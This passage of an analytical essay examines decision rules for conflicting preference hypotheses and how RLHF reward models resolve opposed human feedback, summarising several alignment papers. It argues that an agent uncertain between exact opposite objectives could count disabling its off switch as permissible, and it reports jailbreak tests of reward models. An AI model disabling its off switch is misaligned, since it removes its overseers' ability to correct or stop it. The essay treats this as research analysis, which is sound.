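Conditional value at risk, a measure used in finance, is a compromise between maximin and the weighted sum. The system lists the hypotheses from the lowest score to the highest, takes them in order until their weights add up to a share α of the total, and averages their scores by weight. If α is close to zero, this is maximin, and if α is 1, it is the weighted sum.

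With the park's usual weights, (1, 1) scores −1 under −T and −Q, which together have 0.25 of the weight, and 1 under the other two. For any α of at least 0.25, its worst-share average is therefore

(−0.25 + (α − 0.25)) / α = (α − 0.5) / α.

| Share α | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
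| 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The present park is the best design below one half, and (1, 1) is the best above it. At exactly one half, every design with x = y between 0 and 1 ties, and designs with unequal x and y do worse. If x is larger than y, for example, the average is negative because the loss under −T grows with x, while the gains that count towards the average come only from Q.

The threshold of one half is twice the weight of the hypotheses that lose from (1, 1), so this rule does respond to evidence. For trees alone, planting everywhere is better than doing nothing when α exceeds twice the probability of −T. If T and −T start with equal weight, any α above about 0.00000012 is enough after the 20 answers.

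If opposites have equal weight, the threshold rises to 1, so the system leaves the park alone for every α below 1. At α = 1, the rule becomes the weighted sum, and all designs tie. Even slight caution therefore settles a balanced case in favour of doing nothing, which is worrying if doing nothing is dangerous.

Like maximin, the compromise also depends on where zero is. Suppose T has a probability of 0.8, −T has 0.2, and α is 0.3. The system then leaves the trees alone. But if 2 is added to the utility of −T, T always has the lower score, and the system plants trees everywhere. The full weighted sum doesn't have this problem, because the constant adds the same amount to every design's total.

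### Leaving options unranked

Another response to conflicting hypotheses is to let preferences be incomplete. One option is then better than another only if it is better according to every hypothesis, and an option is permissible unless another option is better than it. No option can be better than another according to both U and −U, so a single opposed pair makes every option permissible. Under the Pareto criterion, a single pair is not enough to do this.

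Leaving two options unranked is different from being indifferent between them. A weighted sum that ties at equal weights will favour trees as soon as one more answer supports T. Under the permissibility rule, trees and lawn stay unranked until the learner drops −T altogether, however many answers favour trees. Until then, the system may plant trees one year and clear them the next, since each step is permissible.

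Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people should nevertheless have partially ordered or uncertain objectives. He starts from theorems about the ethics of population size. In each theorem, conditions that most people find compelling require every world in a cycle of possible worlds to be better than the next, so no complete ranking can satisfy them all. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build a ranking that simply violates one of the conditions, because there is so little agreement about which to give up.

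He considers two kinds of uncertain objective. The first leaves some comparisons open. At least two steps in the cycle must then remain open, because if only one did, the others would settle it by transitivity. The second gives a probability that one world is better than another. Any complete ranking violates at least one of the comparisons required in the cycle, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1. In a cycle of n steps, at least one comparison must therefore have a probability of at least 1/n of being violated. In the cycle of pond, playground and café, each majority has 0.633 of the weight, so each step is violated with probability 0.367, slightly above the bound of one third.

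Eckersley admits that it's hard to say how a system should act when its objective leaves options unranked. It could do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random, treat the options as equal, look for a clearly better one or do research to break the tie. He calls none of these ideal. If the system has a probability that each action is best, he suggests that it could take the action with the highest probability when that exceeds the next highest by more than some margin δ, and otherwise ask for supervision.

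This second suggestion is more useful for opposed hypotheses. If an indifferent hypothesis counts half for each side, (1, 1) has a probability of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 of being better than a design with the same trees but less quiet. Its lead over such designs is 0.20, which is smaller than its lead over any others, so the system chooses (1, 1) if δ is less than 0.20 and asks if δ is greater. If the weights are balanced, every comparison has a probability of one half, so the system always asks. Asking is a better response to a tie than returning to the baseline without asking, provided that the supervisor's answers can separate U from −U, which they can't for (p, R) and (−p, −R).

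Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. This seems doubtful when the uncertainty includes exact opposites and the agent may take any permissible action. If disabling the off switch is worse under U, it is better under −U, so it is permissible. For uncertainty to restrain the agent, the designer has to add a rule, such as one requiring the agent to ask first.

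### When people reserve judgement

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, model people who are unsure of their own tastes. Each person has a set of utility functions and judges one option at least as good as another only if every function in the set ranks it at least as high. Suppose Ann wants trees and has utility x. Ben is sure he likes quiet but can't decide about trees, so his utility functions are ax + y for every a from −1 to 1. Ann prefers (1, 0) to the present park, and Ben reserves judgement. The ordinary Pareto principle doesn't apply, because they don't both prefer the trees. But neither of them thinks the present park is at least as good as (1, 0). Under Kurata and Nakamura's principle, Pareto\*, the planner shouldn't think so either, but may prefer the trees or reserve judgement.

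A version of Harsanyi's theorem holds for Pareto\*. For any combination of one utility function from each person's set, the planner's set must contain a weighted sum of those functions, with non-negative weights that are not all zero. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon had shown that under ordinary Pareto each of the planner's utility functions must be such a sum, but the planner could still ignore many combinations. Under Pareto\*, the planner can't drop a utility function that everybody considers plausible. A designer who takes this seriously would have a reason not to discard hypotheses just to form a convenient coalition.

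However, the theorem assumes a "no-conflict pair", two outcomes that every utility function in every set ranks the same way. If one person's set contains U and another's contains −U, there is no such pair. If the two people have no other utility functions, Pareto\* doesn't restrict the planner, because no option can be worse by both U and −U, so the planner could care only about the number of benches. Kurata and Nakamura's model also doesn't allow one person to hold both U and −U, because each set must include all mixtures of its members, and an equal mixture of U and −U is constant, which the model excludes.

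We can still apply the principle itself to such people. If every visitor's set were {T, −T, Q, −Q}, each would reserve judgement between any two different designs, and Pareto\* would require the system to do the same. That is reasonable if the visitors can't decide. But the learner's hypothesis set represents its uncertainty about what they want, and each visitor may have a definite preference. If we treated the learner's uncertainty as the visitors' indecision, Pareto\* would forbid the system to favour trees even when it is almost certain that everyone wants them.

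## Training on opposed human feedback

So far, U and −U have been hypotheses about what the same visitors want, so at most one of them could be true. When developers train a language model on feedback from many people, both can be true, because some people want the opposite of what others want. Whatever the model does, some real people then lose out. Fairness therefore becomes a reason to prefer one criterion to another, which it wasn't when the losing hypothesis described preferences nobody had. The usual training methods have no explicit rule for such conflicts, but in effect they often resolve them by something close to majority rule.

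### How a 60% majority gets 98% of the answers

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y), using the Bradley–Terry assumption that people prefer A to B with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Finally, they adjust the language model to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is a strength β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' probability distributions differ.

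If the optimisation is perfect, the trained model gives each answer with probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r(y)/β), as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. The fitted reward for A is then higher than the reward for B by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the trained model's odds of A to B are 1.5^(1/β).

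| Penalty strength β | Odds of A to B | Share of answers that are A | Average chance of getting the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% | 60% |

If these were two hypotheses about one person, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the smallest β would be best, because sometimes giving the less probable answer lowers the chance of giving the right one. With two groups of people, β = 1 has the advantage that each group gets its preferred answer in proportion to its share of the population. But this holds only if the starting model gives A and B equally often. If it gave B three times as often as A, the model trained with β = 1 would give A only a third of the time. Developers choose β to limit drift from the starting model, so any fair division between groups is a side effect.

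If the groups are equally large, the reward gap is zero and the trained model keeps its starting odds for every β. The starting model then plays the same role as the baseline in bargaining, and the text it learned from before any feedback determines those odds.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the rewards. A then wins every recorded comparison, so no finite reward gap fits the data perfectly. The gap keeps growing until training stops, and A can displace B even when β = 1.

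### The reward model as a vote count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when there are more than two answers, the reward fitted by this procedure ranks them by their Borda count, which here means the average probability of beating another answer chosen at random. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer. The paper uses "hidden context" for anything that affects people's comparisons but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is making the comparison.

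Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the argument. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by how often they win.

If a share w of the population has utility U and the rest have −U, the win rates rank the options by U when w is above one half and by −U when it is below, so the larger group determines the whole ranking. In the park example, if 60% want trees and 40% want lawn, the win rates are 0.6 for trees, 0.5 for the present park and 0.4 for lawn. When utilities are exact opposites, the Borda count never ranks a compromise first, despite its reputation for favouring compromises.

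The minority can change this by lying. If they say the present park is their favourite and lawn their second choice, the park's win rate rises to 0.7 and the park beats trees. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF gives people this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

Win rates also don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps American students apply to college and could tell them about the Pell Grant, financial aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 0.1 in utility from reading about it, while the other 20% gain 1. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.12 but loses 80% of the comparisons. With β = 0.1, training would reduce the odds of mentioning it by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. The two groups' preferences are exact opposites on different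 scales, like y and −10y. Comparisons alone don't always contain enough information to rank answers by average utility, so no method of fitting rewards to them would solve this in general.

Hidden context can also come from the instructions that annotators receive. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The first result column shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

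| Training data and method | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a distribution of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, using the lowest 1% of the distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use a model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. Judging answers by the bottom of that range resembles the cautious rules for hypotheses. It roughly halved the rate of harmful choices compared with the ordinary model trained on both kinds of data.

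This remedy doesn't work for two equally large groups that are exactly opposed. Every comparison splits evenly, and a model can fit the data perfectly by giving all answers the same distribution of scores, however wide or narrow, so the present park looks no safer than trees or lawn. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't distinguish such a population from an indifferent one, but that two per person can be enough under mild conditions. Visitors with opposed views would either prefer trees to the present park and the park to lawn, or have both preferences reversed. Indifferent visitors who answered at random would give all four combinations of answers equally often.

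### A reward that everyone disagrees with

If everyone prefers answer A to answer B, a trained reward model should at least score A higher, and it does if every answer has its own freely adjustable score. But real reward models have to generalise to new answers, so they compute scores from features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a linear reward model can then rank B above A despite the unanimous preference for A. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry method and a wide class of alternatives.

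Their counterexample uses six park designs, each described by its amounts of trees and benches. Designs a, b and c are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Each has a near-copy with 0.01 fewer trees, and the copy of c, called c′, also has 0.005 more benches. Suppose 60% of visitors like trees and like benches four times as much, while 40% dislike trees and don't care about benches. The groups disagree about every pair of designs except c and c′. Both prefer c′, the first group because it has more benches and the second because it has fewer trees.

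Of the 15 possible pairs, 12 compare designs that differ substantially, and these largely determine the fit. Design a beats b by 60 to 40, and b beats c by the same margin. Designs a and b differ by one unit of trees, while b and c differ by one unit of trees and one of benches, so the model attributes both results to the trees. The best fit gives trees a coefficient of about 0.27 and benches a coefficient close to zero. Design c′ has slightly fewer trees than c, so it gets a lower reward, although every visitor prefers it.

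If the 40% preferred c to c′, the groups would be exactly opposed and no preference would be unanimous. The model would still rank c above c′, matching the minority on this pair but the majority on the large differences. So a linear reward model may not apply majority rule consistently even when the groups' preferences are exact opposites.

Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that respects both unanimous preferences and, where a linear reward model can represent them, consistent majorities. It ranks answers from the top down. For each place, it considers only the answers that a linear reward could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most pairwise majority votes. Ge and colleagues presented this as theory and didn't claim it would outperform existing methods in practice.

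Later work has looked for more practical solutions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the standard linear fit. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) instead suggest changing which comparisons people make. They show that linear rewards respect unanimity in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two answers are the same distance apart in every pair. The park comparisons are far from even, because almost all the large differences involve trees.

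### Protecting the smaller group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies the maximin rule to groups of people. It uses a separate reward for each group and trains the language model to maximize the expected reward of the worst-off group, minus the usual KL penalty. The egalitarian argument for this is stronger than any argument for applying maximin to hypotheses, because every group consists of real people.

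Suppose answer A is worth 1 to one group and −1 to the other, and answer B the reverse. If the starting odds are even, the trained model gives each answer half the time, including when one group has 1% of the population and the other has 99%. Developers who use this method therefore need a good reason for how they divide people into groups.

The method also requires comparing reward levels between groups, but pairwise comparisons only reveal differences in reward within each group. Suppose the developer gives each group's less preferred answer a reward of zero. If A is worth 1 to the first group and B is worth 10 to the second, then, ignoring the penalty, the groups' expected rewards are equal when the model gives A ten times out of eleven, so the second group gets its preferred answer less often despite having more at stake.

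### Average utility and maximal lotteries

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility is lost because the model learns only from comparisons. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. It assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person prefers A to B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λd)), where d is A's utility minus B's for that person. λ measures how consistently people choose the answer they value more.

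If one group has utility U and the other has 1 − U, there is no loss when there is no limit on how far the model can move from its starting point, because the rankings by win rate and by average utility both match the larger group's ranking.

Losses can arise when the groups have opposite preferences but unequal stakes. Suppose A gives 60% of people a utility of 0.1 and B gives the other 40% a utility of 1, with everything else worth zero. The average utility is 0.06 for A and 0.40 for B. If λ is 10, the majority's answers are so inconsistent that A wins only 44% of comparisons, and the method correctly picks B. If λ is 50, A wins 60% and the method picks A, although its average utility is only 15% of B's. More consistent answers can lead to a worse decision because they contain fewer of the mistakes that show how little the majority cares.

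Gölz and colleagues show that some of this loss is unavoidable. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about λ/2 when λ is large. For λ = 10, in some populations no method can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best average utility. RLHF's distortion is at least about λ without a limit on drift, and it can grow exponentially in λ with one. If the pairs that people compare are chosen in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion may have no upper bound.

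An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible rate, λ/2, with or without the limit on drift. It trains a model whose answers do as well as possible in pairwise comparisons with any rival model's. Without the limit, the result is a maximal lottery.

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues compared the two approaches by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. Each dataset had 2,048 simulated comparisons. When 60% of them favoured blue over red and 40% favoured red over blue, both approaches produced a model that almost always answered blue.

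They then added green. The majority ranked the colours blue, red, green and the minority ranked them red, green, blue. RLHF switched to answering red almost every time, while the maximal lottery method stayed with blue. With five voters, red wins 7 pairwise votes, blue 6 and green 2, which explains the switch. But these groups are no longer exact opposites. If the minority had reversed the majority's ranking to green, red, blue, the totals would have been 6 for blue, 5 for red and 4 for green, so RLHF should also have stayed with blue.

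In a third test, the preferences formed a cycle. The maximal lottery method gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF arbitrarily settled on one. This is an advantage, as is the method's resistance to irrelevant options, but neither helps a minority that is exactly opposed to the majority. In that case, a maximal lottery always gives the majority's answer, even if the majority is only 51%, so it divides the answers less evenly than RLHF does with a large β.

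### Weights that depend on the action

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) questions whether a system should always follow a unanimous preference. It models a system that weights ethical theories by how many people hold them, but adjusts those weights for each action. For example, a theory that depends on predicting consequences gets less weight for an action whose consequences are hard to predict.

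In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either a store of scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. One theory gives the left room a score of 1 and the right room 0. The other gives them 4 and 3, so both favour the left. The theories' weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room, but 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. The weighted scores are then

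- left: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2;
- right: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61.

The robot therefore goes right, against both theories. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Women applying to the University of California, Berkeley had higher admission rates than men in most of the largest departments but a lower rate overall, because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation isn't necessarily a fault.

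The example is less convincing than it looks because its result depends on where each theory's scale begins. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores doesn't change which room is better under that theory, or by how much. But the left room then scores 1 and the right room 0, so the robot goes left. Unless zero has a fixed meaning for each theory, the reversal gives no reason to override a unanimous preference.

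Two exactly opposed theories never agree that one action is better than another, so a system cannot override a preference they share. It can still override their shared indifference if the theories' weights vary by action. Suppose one theory gives two actions a score of 1 and its opposite gives both −1. If the first theory has a weight of 0.6 for one action and 0.9 for the other, and its opposite has the remaining weight, the totals are 0.2 and 0.8. The system ranks the second action higher although each theory gives both actions the same score, which violates the Pareto indifference premise of Harsanyi's theorem.

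### Different answers for different people

All these methods look for a single policy that treats everyone alike. If 60% of people want A and 40% want B, no such policy can give more than 60% of people the answer they prefer. A system that asks each person, or infers their preference correctly 90% of the time, can give 90% of both groups what they want. The majority does worse than if the system always gave A, so this isn't a Pareto improvement on that policy. But both groups do better than under an even mix of A and B, much as T and −T both gain when the system can ask visitors what they want. For example, the college assistant could mention the Pell Grant to students who might qualify.

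Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train one model to follow priorities that the user states in the prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. During training, an adversary keeps shifting the mix towards the priorities the model currently serves worst. In tests with up to three objectives, this method gave the best range of trade-offs on most tasks and used about a tenth of the computing time needed to train a separate model for each set of priorities.

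The priorities the adversary can choose from don't include opposite preferences. Since the percentages can't be negative, a user can give humour no weight but can't ask for as little humour as possible. For an objective r, the developer could add its opposite, −r, as a separate objective. With a share v for r and 1 − v for −r, the total reward is (2v − 1)r, so the model could fully satisfy users at either extreme. But at v = 0.5 every answer scores zero, so the model has nothing to learn, and the adversary would probably move towards that point once the model served both extremes well.

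Tailoring answers to each user is harder to justify when the answers affect other people. One of Lee and colleagues' sample prompts combines priorities of 80% harmless and 20% helpful with a question about how to make a bomb. A user should not be able to set harmlessness to zero in that case, because the people a bomb might injure also have a stake in the answer.

Some decisions can't be tailored to each person. The robot can save only one of the two rooms, and everyone who uses the park gets the same trees. The city could still divide the ground between trees and lawn according to how many visitors want each, which would give the minority something they wouldn't get under majority rule. This is only a compromise, because a visitor who wants trees everywhere still gets some lawn.
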